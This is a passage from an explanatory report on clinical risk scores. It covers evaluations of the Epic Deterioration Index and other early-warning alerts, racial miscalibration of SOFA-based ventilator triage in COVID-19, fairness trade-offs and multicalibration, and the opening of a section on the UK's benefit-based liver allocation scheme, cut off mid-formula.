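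Byrd and colleagues ran a larger test at eight hospitals in the University of Minnesota's network, again with hidden scores. Of 13,918 hospitalizations in early 2021, 1,436 (10%) ended in deterioration. The AUROC was 0.76 when they checked each score against the next 12 hours, and 0.69 when they used each patient's highest score. Deterioration followed only 10% of the scores that reached 68.3, almost the same threshold as in Michigan.

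Much of the gap between 74% and 10% comes from how the two teams counted. The Michigan team counted patients and looked at the rest of their stay, while the Minnesota team counted every 15-minute score and looked 12 hours ahead. The COVID-19 patients were also more likely to deteriorate. What a score of 68 means therefore depends on the patients and the period.

Both teams' calibration plots showed that the index overstates risk if staff read it as a probability. Byrd and colleagues suggest that an equation covering two different outcomes should not be expected to give a calibrated probability of either. This is a likelier explanation than the teams' decision not to count calls to the rapid response team as deterioration, although Epic had included them in the target. To raise the Minnesota figure from 10% to 68%, such calls would have had to outnumber all the counted events by almost six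 to one.

### Six scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of stays, the patient died on the ward or moved from there to intensive care. Three of the scores were commercial: the Epic index, the Rothman Index and eCART, which uses gradient-boosted trees. The others were simple point systems that a nurse can work out on paper, including the British National Early Warning Score (NEWS). To compare them fairly, the researchers set each score's lower threshold to give about the same sensitivity as a NEWS of 5, and its upper threshold to give about the same share of false alarms among stable patients as a NEWS of 7.

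| Score | AUROC | Positive predictive value, lower threshold | Positive predictive value, upper threshold | Median warning, upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 h |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 h |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 h |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 h |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 h |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 h |

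The Epic index had the lowest positive predictive value at both thresholds, below that of free point systems. eCART ranked first, but two of the researchers hold a patent on it, so its lead needs confirmation by people with no stake in it. The Epic index had appeared to do better than NEWS in two earlier studies, at Michigan and Vanderbilt.

The article reports no measure of calibration, but the results at the upper thresholds indicate that neither score can be read as a percentage chance of death or transfer within 24 hours. The upper threshold for the Epic index was 54, and 14.5% of scores at or above it came before a death or transfer in that period. For eCART, the threshold was 97 and the figure was 23.3%.

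The index's ranking of patients holds up better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled its external validations, covering 542,983 encounters, and found an AUROC of 0.79, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.80. Outside tests of the index's discrimination mostly match Epic's claims, whereas Epic's first sepsis model fell far short of its advertised accuracy in Michigan.

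### Alerts that prevent what they predict

The tests in Michigan and Minnesota kept the scores hidden from staff because an alert's accuracy is hard to measure once staff respond to it. If they rescue the patient, the alert is recorded as a false alarm.

Suppose a score flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without help, 30% of the flagged patients and 2% of the other 900 would deteriorate.

| | Alert hidden | Response prevents half the flagged cases | Response prevents all the flagged cases |
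|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 45% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

The score is the same in all three columns. With a perfect response, it looks worse than guessing, and a stated risk of 30% looks far too high. A model retrained on those records would give such patients low scores, and the hospital would stop sending the help that had kept them well.

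As with sepsis, live alerts can also make a score look more accurate than it is if they prompt calls to the rapid response team and those calls count as deterioration. Edelson and colleagues suspect that this may have raised the Epic index's measured accuracy in the Vanderbilt study. Staff at Yale could also see the Epic scores, and four of the seven hospitals sent alerts to nurses' phones. Results were similar at the other three, which makes a large distortion less likely.

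*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) measured the effect of an Epic alert at Stanford by comparing patients who scored just above and just below its threshold. The study covered 9,938 patients on four general medicine units, where a score of 65 set off an alert and a joint review by nurses and doctors. A patient who scores 66 is hardly sicker than one who scores 64, but only the first gets the review. The rate of emergency calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower for patients just above the threshold than for those just below. If the review had no effect, the patients just above should have fared about the same or slightly worse.

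This is good evidence that a working alert can prevent the outcome it predicts. But it applies only to patients near the threshold, and two of the three outcomes depend on decisions by staff who knew about the alert. A team that has just reviewed a patient may see no need for an emergency call, whether or not the review made the patient safer. Death is a better test because it is much harder to influence in this way.

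### Alarm fatigue

Staff who get too many false alarms begin to ignore alarms in general. In the Minnesota data, Byrd and colleagues had to set the threshold at 37.4 to catch half of the deteriorations. At that threshold, clinicians would have to look at 48 scores to find one patient who was about to deteriorate. At 68.3 they would look at 10, but the index would catch only 8% of the cases.

Ignored alarms can cancel the benefit of a sensitive threshold. At Yale, the Epic index caught 51% of deteriorations at a threshold of 41 and 24% at 54. If nurses answered 90% of alerts at the higher threshold but, worn down by false alarms, only 40% at the lower one, they would reach 22% of deteriorating patients with the higher threshold and 20% with the lower. Better discrimination reduces the number of false alarms. At the lower thresholds, eCART would have flagged 47,710 fewer patients than the Epic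 index over the whole study and caught 304 more deteriorations.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a hospital study by Bedoya and others in which an automated version of NEWS made no difference to deaths or transfers. Clinicians complained of excessive alerts, and nurses largely ignored the score.

The health system Kaiser Permanente designed its Advance Alert Monitor in Northern California with this problem in mind. Ward staff never see the score. When a patient's risk of deterioration over the next 12 hours reaches 8%, the alert goes to a specially trained nurse working remotely, who reads the chart and phones a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The rapid-response nurse, who has no other patients, assesses the patient and contacts the doctor. The doctor may start treatment, move the patient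 to intensive care or arrange palliative care. The model produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, with an AUROC of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 49%.

### Fewer deaths at Kaiser

Kaiser introduced the program at 19 hospitals in stages between 2016 and 2019, which let Escobar and colleagues compare hospitals that had it with those still waiting for it. They calculated afterwards which patients at the waiting hospitals would have set off an alert. The alert threshold was reached in 43,949 hospitalizations, 15,487 of them with the program running. Within 30 days of reaching it, 15.8% of patients died with the program and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, hospital and the general trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program. They estimated that the program prevented about 520 deaths a year.

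Comparing patients above the same threshold avoids the problem with the accuracy figures, since a rescued patient still counts as a survivor. The main weakness is that Kaiser randomized the order of only the first three hospitals and ordered the other 16 by practical convenience. The researchers also found no consistent changes in treatment that could explain the lower mortality, so they could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture.

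If a change in culture explained the improvement, it might also have helped the patients who never reached the threshold. Their risk of death fell by only 3%, a difference that could easily be chance. That their risk did not rise suggests that the attention given to flagged patients did not come at the expense of the others. Still, a hospital might have improved its care of the very sick for reasons unrelated to the alert.

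### Before-and-after evidence from Wales, London and New Jersey

Comparisons over time are weaker when there are no hospitals still waiting to adopt the alert, because hospital mortality often changes on its own. Escobar and colleagues mention a study of 292 Australian hospitals where deaths were already falling before they adopted a rapid-response system.

Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British hospital before and after it began sending abnormal vital signs automatically to its rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the alerts or something else that changed there caused the fall.

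London's digital sepsis alert has a similar problem on a larger scale. *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary by ARC Northwest London, which evaluated the alert, reports that flagged patients had a 14% lower relative risk of dying in hospital and were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour. The alert could plausibly have reduced deaths by speeding up antibiotics, whereas Kaiser's researchers could not show a plausible route to fewer deaths. But the hospitals did not assign patients to the alert at random, and doctors who were paying more attention to sepsis in general would also have treated it sooner.

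The largest such study of the Epic Deterioration Index appeared in NEJM AI in July 2026. Thomas Nahass and his colleagues evaluated the index's introduction at 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, where a score in the highest-risk range automatically notified the rapid response team. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that, among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of hospital stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

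After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The raw percentages imply a 24% fall, so recorded differences between the patients accounted for roughly a quarter of the improvement. Differences missing from the records could account for more.

The extra calls alone seem unlikely to explain the drop in deaths. An 18% reduction in the odds of death, from a starting death rate of 23.1%, means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, and there were 12 more stays with a call per 100. If the extra calls were the only cause, about one in four of them saved a life, which seems too many when the team often arrives to find a patient already receiving good care. Faster calls for patients who would have had a call anyway may have contributed, as may the staff training that came with the alert. The researchers credit the whole package, including education and greater awareness.

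### Prompt confirmation of TREWS alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, alerts clinicians to possible sepsis and prompts them to confirm or dismiss the alert. In a study by Roy Adams and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, the system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they got antibiotics. After adjustment for the patients' condition, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that the difference was 4.5 points in high-risk patients, and that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the technology.

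Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it measures the difference between a prompt and a slow response. The two groups could also have differed in other ways. Doctors confirm sepsis quickly when the signs are clear, while slow confirmation may point to a puzzling case, a patient with several serious diseases, or a ward with too few nurses. Each of these could raise mortality whatever the software did. Bias could also make prompt responses look less effective than they are, since the most obviously ill patients probably get the fastest response and are more likely to die.

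The researchers adjusted for severity, but this only accounts for differences that show up in the records, which are poor at capturing how confusing a patient looked or how busy the ward was. Some doctors who confirmed the alert promptly may already have suspected sepsis, in which case their click was a sign of good care, not the cause of it. The result is consistent with the alert saving lives, but it is weaker evidence than Kaiser's, where the comparison patients had no alert.

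### Randomized trials

An early randomized trial by Kollef and others sent alerts on some patients to a rapid response team and withheld them for others. Patients whose alerts reached the team left hospital sooner, but deaths and admissions to intensive care did not differ between the groups. Escobar and colleagues consider the trial more rigorous than their own study at Kaiser but much smaller, so it could have missed an effect as modest as the one they found.

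SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial, tested a sepsis alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. In this design, every ward eventually gets the intervention, at a randomly assigned time. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* sets out the schedule. For the first two months, the software computed alerts on all the wards but hid them. The alerts then became visible on five more wards every two months. The trial included about 60,000 patients, and its results appeared in JAMA in 2024. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts.

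Randomizing when each ward began showing alerts prevented the keenest wards from choosing to go first. But most of the months with visible alerts fell late in the trial, so the result depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for changes over time. Some of the wards also took in COVID-19 patients during the trial. The alert was a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and it didn't produce a probability that could be calibrated.

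A trial of a system called CONCERN reported a larger effect. The system uses machine learning to detect patterns in nurses' record-keeping, since nurses tend to check on patients and write notes more often when they are worried. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial randomized 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 admissions.

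That is an unadjusted relative reduction of 42%, far more than at Kaiser or in Saudi Arabia. With 74 units, differences between them that randomization did not even out could account for some of the reduction. A strong effect is also plausible, because the system passes on a nurse's worry to doctors who might not have heard about it.

The randomized trials support the claim that ward alerts can reduce deaths, though one smaller trial had a null result. None of them tested the Epic Deterioration Index. The evidence for it comes from the New Jersey rollout and the Stanford comparison.

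### Where machine learning adds most

*Complex models, marginal benefits*, a preprint covering 2.16 million admissions at 15 Danish hospitals, compared a machine-learned score for predicting death within 24 hours with the simpler NEWS. The researchers weighted the patients statistically to allow for treatment that might have prevented a predicted death. The machine-learned score had an AUROC of 0.932, against 0.902 for NEWS. In net benefit, the gain was at most 1.8 additional correct identifications per 10,000 patients.

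The later version in *The Lancet Digital Health* breaks the result down by risk. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports a gain of 0.9 per 10,000 for patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and 78.1 per 10,000 for those with 7 or more. A NEWS without blood pressure and temperature did almost as well as the full one in the low-risk group, but made 60.2 fewer correct identifications per 10,000 in the high-risk group.

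Part of this contrast is unavoidable because net benefit can never exceed the share of patients who have the outcome. If 10 in 10,000 low-risk patients die within a day, even a perfect score cannot have a net benefit above 10 per 10,000. The advice still makes sense: a hospital could use a quick score for everybody and keep the complex model for the sickest. But the study used past records and measured how well the scores identified patients at risk, so it doesn't show how many deaths the better score would prevent. Patients with a NEWS of 7 already count as high-risk, and staff should be watching them closely.

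### Why a badly calibrated alert can still save lives

In New Jersey, deaths fell after hospitals began to act on a score that overstated risk in Michigan and Minnesota. Both findings can be true because the alert only prompted people to check on the patient.

If missing a deterioration is 20 times as bad as making a needless visit, the threshold rule justifies a visit at any risk above 1/21, or about 5%. At Yale, patients with an Epic score of 54 or more had an average risk of 14.5%. A nurse who read a score of 54 as a 54% risk would overestimate the danger almost fourfold but would still be right to visit. If the hospital used the same score to give intensive-care beds to patients with a risk above 30%, the error would change who got one.

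The hospital can also set the threshold without trusting the score's scale. It runs the score for some months without showing alerts to staff, counts how many patients deteriorate above each possible cut-off, and picks a cut-off that produces no more alerts than staff can handle. This in effect calibrates the score at the cut-off, which is the only point where calibration affects the alerts.

Once the nurse arrives, the decision no longer depends on the score alone. The nurse can repeat the measurements, talk to the patient and find out that a low blood pressure reading came from a badly placed cuff. This protection is weaker if the score influences the nurse's judgment. Edelson and colleagues cite an experiment by Jabbour and others in which clinicians tended to follow an AI model even when it was biased. Kaiser kept its scores off the wards to prevent alarm fatigue, which also gives bedside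 staff less reason to defer to a score.

An alert system doesn't help a patient whose score is too low, because no alert goes out. Singh and colleagues considered using the index to pick COVID-19 patients who could safely move to a field hospital. Of the patients whose score stayed below 37.9 for the first 48 hours, 10% still deteriorated later, so Singh and colleagues advised against reducing anyone's care on the score alone. A needless alert takes some of a nurse's time, but a patient sent to a field hospital by mistake has fewer people nearby to notice the error.

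## Ventilator triage by SOFA score in the COVID-19 pandemic

American states drew up plans, called crisis standards of care, for allocating ventilators in a shortage. The plans replace first come, first served with a rule meant to save as many lives as possible. Under them, a high deterioration score, which gets a patient extra attention on an ordinary ward, lowered a patient's priority for a ventilator. *Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines* (Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 30 states developed such plans during the pandemic. Nearly 90% of the states with a triage formula based it on the SOFA score.

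SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, for a total of 0 to 24: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. According to *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, a European working group developed it in 1994 to describe how badly a patient's organs were failing. It was later used to predict death. A SOFA score is not a probability, so testing its calibration by race means checking whether patients with the same score die equally often in each group.

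Triage teams use the total SOFA score to assign patients to priority tiers. Pennsylvania's system divided scores at 6, 9 and 12, with top priority for scores below 6 and lowest priority for scores of 12 or more. New York's top tier went up to 7 and Maryland's up to 8. In a severe shortage, only the top tier would get ventilators. Ranking patients by their chance of surviving with treatment is more defensible here than in the drowning example. Few people who need a ventilator survive without one, so their chance of surviving with one is close to how much it improves their chance of survival.

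Hospitals hardly ever used the tiers. Alaska and Idaho activated crisis standards that permitted ventilator rationing, and New York City had one documented case of rationing under the state's exclusion criteria in the first surge. Los Angeles County came close to activating its plan. Almost all the evidence therefore comes from applying the rules afterwards to patients who did get a ventilator or an intensive-care bed. An advantage of this approach is that researchers can identify survivors who would have been refused treatment under the rules.

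### Deaths by race at the same score

*Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) studied 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA had an AUROC of 0.68 for predicting death in hospital. It overestimated deaths among the 27,644 Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. LAPS2, a more detailed score built from laboratory results and vital signs, ranked patients better (0.76) and was better calibrated, but it erred in the same directions.

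Two figures from this study are widely repeated, and the first is easy to misread. The abstract puts 81.6% of Black patients in lower-priority categories and says that 9.4% of all Black patients were wrongly excluded from the top one. Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya repeat that wording in *Sequential organ failure assessment, ventilator rationing and evolving triage guidance*. But in Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, a member of the research team says that about 81% of the Black patients in the lower categories, and 9% of all Black patients, were wrongly excluded. On this reading, both percentages describe the same group of roughly 2,600 patients, and the lower categories held about 3,200 Black patients, which is 11.5% of all Black patients rather than 81.6%.

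*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, including 16,688 stays by Black patients. The shares of patients who died in hospital, grouped by Pennsylvania's tiers, were as follows.

| SOFA score | Priority | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
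|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–8 | 2 | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| 9–11 | 3 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 or more | 4 | 50.1% | 47.7% |

The difference in the third row is in the opposite direction, and chance could explain the differences in the last two. The gap is clearest in the top tier, where the odds of death were 35% lower for Black patients after adjustment for hospital. The paper's headline figure, 2% lower odds at the same score, is much smaller, but it comes from an interaction between race and the score, so it is better read as a change per SOFA point than as the whole gap.

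Miller and colleagues counted the Black patients to whom the tiers gave too low a priority. They raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, the increase needed for those who qualified for a ventilator to have the same adjusted mortality as the white patients who qualified. In a severe shortage under Pennsylvania's rules, this moved 2,601 stays into the top tier, or 15.6% of all stays by Black patients. The share fell to 9.0% and 6.5% under the higher cut-offs of New York and Maryland, respectively.

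These counts probably overstate the number of individuals misjudged, because equal average mortality among everyone who qualifies does not mean equal risk at the cut-off, where the decision is made. In the 6 to 8 tier, the death rate was 1.5 percentage points lower for Black patients than for white patients. Among white patients, mortality was about 11 percentage points higher in the next tier, where scores are roughly three SOFA points higher. The 1.5-point gap in mortality is therefore equivalent to about half a SOFA point, perhaps somewhat more after adjustment for hospital. A shift of two SOFA points would put some Black patients ahead of white patients with a better chance of survival. The bias is real, but a smaller correction would match patients' odds near the cut-off.

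Other evidence mostly agrees on the direction. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group, with the poorest calibration for Black and Hispanic patients. All three scores did better among the sickest patients. But Miller's patients fell ill before COVID-19, and results for the disease are less uniform. Gershengorn and others found SOFA about equally accurate across racial and ethnic groups, both with and without COVID-19, as cited in *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity* (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023).

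### How creatinine can cost a patient a ventilator

The kidney points are the most likely source of the error. They depend largely on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Miller and colleagues note that Black patients have higher average creatinine than white patients with equivalent kidney function. In their data, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney subscore. The blood-clotting points erred in the opposite direction, and the other four subscores showed no significant difference.

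Suppose two patients have the same chance of surviving on a ventilator and their kidneys work equally well. Each has 3 SOFA points for the lungs, 1 for circulation and 1 for platelets. The first has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL and the second has 1.3. SOFA adds a kidney point from 1.2 upward, so their totals are 5 and 6. Pennsylvania's rules put only the first patient in the top tier. If there are only enough ventilators for that tier, the second patient doesn't get one because of a 0.2 mg/dL difference in creatinine.

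SOFA also fails to distinguish long-standing kidney disease from a sudden decline in kidney function. A patient whose creatinine has been 2.1 for years gets 2 points, the same as a patient whose creatinine has just risen to 2.1, though the sudden rise is usually the worse sign. In Miller's data, 20.4% of stays by Black patients involved a history of kidney disease, compared with 11.9% of stays by white patients. Some states also counted chronic illnesses separately, so kidney disease could count against a patient twice.

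When Ashana and colleagues dropped creatinine from the score, the racial miscalibration shrank. But failing kidneys are a danger sign, and a score without creatinine does not distinguish a patient whose kidneys have just shut down from one whose kidneys are fine. Schmidt and colleagues list other options, including adjusting the creatinine points and using a different measure of kidney function.

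Creatinine is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SOFA also leaves out age, and the Black patients in Miller's data were on average almost eight years younger than the white patients. Among the patients used to build the model in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, SOFA alone predicted that 23.6% of Black patients would die, and 20.5% did. For white patients it predicted 22.9%, and 25.9% died. Adding age changed the predictions to 22.7% for Black patients and 24.6% for white patients, which removed less than a third of the error for Black patients and more than half of it for white patients. Miller and colleagues also found that some of the disparity remained after they adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis.

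### How well whole triage formulas chose

A triage formula without racial bias can still select the wrong patients. Jezmir and colleagues tested three formulas on 2,272 adults with COVID-19 who went on a ventilator on their first day in intensive care. New York's formula grouped patients into three tiers by SOFA score and broke ties by lottery. Colorado's, tested in slightly modified form, added points for chronic illnesses. The third was hypothetical and ranked patients by raw SOFA score. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of two or five patients, each including both survivors and patients who had died, and used each formula to allocate one ventilator per group.

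| | New York | Colorado | Raw SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for death within 28 days | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Pairs decided without a lottery | 51% | 77% | 89% |
| Survivor chosen in those pairs | 72% | 72% | 65% |
| Groups of five decided without a lottery | 6% | 58% | 78% |
| Survivor chosen in those groups | 64% | 74% | 66% |

With five candidates for a ventilator, New York's formula chose by lottery 94% of the time. Including these lotteries, it chose a survivor in 61% of groups, so chance alone would achieve roughly the same rate. Colorado's formula chose a survivor in 70% of groups. Raw SOFA did so in about 65%, only about four points better than chance.

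The table also shows the tradeoff in using tiers, which treat scores of 0 and 5 as equal but 5 and 6 as different. This discards information and makes a single point decisive at the boundary. The advantage is that tiers leave many close calls to chance. Raw scores decide nearly every pair, even those one point apart, and are wrong more often than tiers when they decide. Tiers also masked the racial difference, in large part because of the lottery. With five candidates, raw SOFA picked a survivor in 65% of white groups and 60% of Black groups, compared with 61% and 60% under New York's system. Colorado's formula had the largest gap, at 71% for white groups and 63% for Black groups.

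Age improved the choices more than SOFA did. When Jezmir and colleagues used age groups to break ties in New York's formula, its success rate with five candidates rose from 61% to 71%. In *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, age alone had an AUROC of 0.795 among 2,648 patients with COVID-19. Many states nevertheless stopped using age as the main tie-breaker after federal guidance, in favor of considering it as part of an individual assessment.

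Many patients whom triage guidelines placed in the lowest priority tier would have survived with a ventilator. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied New York's rules and a guideline by the physicians Douglas White and Bernard Lo to 40,439 patients who had been ventilated before the pandemic. New York's rules put 9% of patients in the lowest tier and White and Lo's guideline put 4% there, but only 1.6% were in the lowest tier under both, so a patient's priority for a ventilator could depend on which guideline the hospital had adopted. Of the patients in the lowest tier, 39% of those placed there by New York's rules survived, as did 56% of those placed there by White and Lo's guideline.

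### Calibration and error rates cannot both be equal

Even if a state corrected its score so that a given number meant the same risk for everyone, one group could still lose a larger share of its potential survivors than another. If an accurate score had two values, 20% and 60% risk of death on a ventilator, and a triage rule refused everyone at 60%, about 40% of the patients refused would have survived with a ventilator. A group with a larger share of its patients at 60% would therefore lose a larger share of its potential survivors.

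| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 20% risk | 80 | 40 |
| Patients at 60% risk, all refused | 20 | 60 |
| Would die even with a ventilator | 28 | 44 |
| Would survive with a ventilator | 72 | 56 |
| Would survive but are refused | 8 | 24 |
| Share of would-be survivors refused | 11% | 43% |

The arithmetic leaves no way out. Let d be the share of a group who would die even with a ventilator, s the share of those patients whom the rule refuses (its sensitivity), and v the share of refused patients who would have died (its positive predictive value). The share of would-be survivors whom the rule refuses is then

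s × d/(1 − d) × (1 − v)/v.

If v is the same in both groups and d differs, then s and the share of survivors refused cannot both be equal across the groups, unless the rule refuses no survivors. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version for scores with any number of values, with exceptions when the groups have equal death rates or prediction is perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a version close to this equation the same year.

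Someone who wants to save the most lives has reason to choose calibration. Equalizing the error rates in the example would mean giving some ventilators to patients in group Y at 60% risk while patients in group X at 20% risk go without. Someone who thinks group Y is sicker because of past injustice may find that acceptable, and the theorem doesn't show which of them is right.

In Miller's data, 8.9% of white patients and 8.2% of Black patients died. The difference in death rates was small, so SOFA's main fault was miscalibration, which a better score can reduce. Riviello, Dechen and O'Donoghue (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, analyzed a triage score during Boston's first surge. The score put 15.2% of Black patients and 8.1% of other patients in the lowest-priority group, according to CIDRAP's *Twice as many Black COVID patients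 deemed lowest priority*. These percentages alone can't show whether the disparity came from a biased score, a correctly scored difference in illness, or some of each.

### Multicalibration and small groups

A score recalibrated for Black patients and for white patients can still be miscalibrated for subgroups, such as older Black women or white patients with kidney disease. In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. The designer lists many groups, which may overlap. For every group and every predicted risk, the observed death rate must match the prediction within a small tolerance.

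An algorithm corrects the predictions in a loop. It searches for a group and a risk level where the predicted and actual death rates differ by more than a set tolerance. For example, if only 20% of Black patients under 50 with a predicted risk of 30% die, it lowers those predictions by ten percentage points and searches again. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error by the share of patients affected times the square of the gap. The loop must end because that error cannot fall below zero.

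The loop works only with enough patients to tell a real gap from chance. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 10%, the observed death rate can easily fall between 4% and 16%. Narrowing that margin from six points to two takes almost 900 patients with the same predicted risk in each group. Even in Miller's large dataset, only 170 stays by Black patients were in Maryland's lowest tier, and 60.6% of them ended in death, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. Miller and colleagues left out patients of other races because there were too few of them. With so few patients, the data can't confirm that a score is calibrated for such a group, even if its designer requires it to be.

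Multicalibration also protects only the groups on the list, and it does not equalize error rates across them. If race defines some of the groups, the triage team has to use race to compute a patient's risk, which many hospitals would be reluctant to do.

### Corrections, lotteries and first come, first served

Critics of SOFA have proposed ways to compensate disadvantaged groups. Mikell and colleagues describe one plan that adjusts Black patients' scores in their favor, one that breaks ties in favor of people from deprived neighborhoods, and reserve systems, which set aside some ventilators for a category such as residents of certain zip codes. Adjusting scores by half a point to correct a known miscalibration serves the goal of saving lives. Reserving ventilators for poor districts is meant to make allocation fairer between communities, even if the score is accurate, and may mean that fewer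 lives are saved.

White and Lo defended their guideline, which New Jersey had adopted. They argued that it weighed four criteria, including age and essential work, and would probably reduce racial disparities. Schmidt and colleagues replied that New Jersey's directive assigned points for only two, SOFA or a similar score and life expectancy, and mentioned the others only as further considerations. White and Lo had revised the guideline in December 2020, but its public website carried the old version until June 2021, and several hundred hospitals had adopted it by then. The directive's text better supports Schmidt and colleagues' account, but their evidence on SOFA does not show whether the four-criterion version would have reduced disparities.

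A lottery avoids biased predictions because it doesn't use predictions. In a simulation by Bhavani and others, summarized by Mikell and colleagues, Black patients with COVID-19 survived less often than average under SOFA-only triage. A lottery removed the significant differences between groups but saved the fewest lives of the four methods tested. Giving ventilators to the youngest first saved the most lives and was also better for Black patients than the lottery, which weakens the case for a lottery as a remedy for them. Schmidt and colleagues object to an unweighted lottery because it ignores the unfair disadvantages people already have when they reach the hospital. A defender can answer that it gives every patient the same chance, and that little is lost by giving up a SOFA ranking that is only slightly better than a random draw.

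First come, first served favors people who live near a hospital or seek help early, and all American crisis standards reject it. New York's plan instead let a triage team take a ventilator away from a patient who was not improving. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* applied that plan to 674 patients from the spring of 2020. Of those who would have lost or been refused a ventilator, 44.4% would have survived with one. Only 34.8% of the new patients who would have received a reallocated ventilator survived, so first come, first served would have saved more lives by leaving the ventilators where they were. A likely reason is that the plan looked for improvement within days, while many patients with COVID-19 needed a ventilator for more than a week.

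### The revised score

In 2025, an international group published SOFA-2, which updates the score to include modern organ-support treatments and sets new cut-offs for points (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*). It keeps the six organ systems and scores each from 0 to 4. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.77 for SOFA and 0.79 for SOFA-2, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*.

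That is a small gain in ranking, and it does not show whether calibration by race improved. SOFA-2 still gives kidney points for creatinine and still leaves out age, so both suspected sources of the miscalibration remain. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* explains that the new cut-offs also change how many patients get each number of points for the lungs, circulation and kidneys. A total of 6 may therefore describe a different patient than it did in 2020. A state that put SOFA-2 into an old plan without moving the tier boundaries would unintentionally change who gets a ventilator.

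## The UK formula that offers livers by predicted benefit

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has ranked most adults who need a new liver by treatment benefit, the extra time alive that a transplant should give them. The ventilator plans instead ranked patients by how likely they were to die. As the drowning example showed, treatment benefit is the measure to use if the aim is to gain as much life as possible. No patient's record contains it, so the transplant service has to estimate it with a formula.

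NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, counted 781 people on the liver waiting list at the end of March 2025. Before 2018, it offered livers to transplant centers by geographic zone, and each center chose among its own patients by need. When it designed the National Liver Offering Scheme, its statisticians simulated several rules. One gave priority to the patient with the shortest expected survival without a transplant, another to the patient with the longest expected survival after one, and a third to the patient with the largest difference between the two. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, the third rule reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life.

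### Two forecasts and a subtraction

The scheme covers livers from donors who have suffered brain death. Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, along with a few other small groups. A random draw then sends one liver in ten to a list for people with unusual conditions, such as itching so severe that they cannot sleep. For the rest, software computes a Transplant Benefit Score for every compatible patient in the country and offers the liver to the one with the highest score. If that patient's doctors decline it, the next patient gets the offer. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

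The score is a subtraction:

score = M2 − M1.

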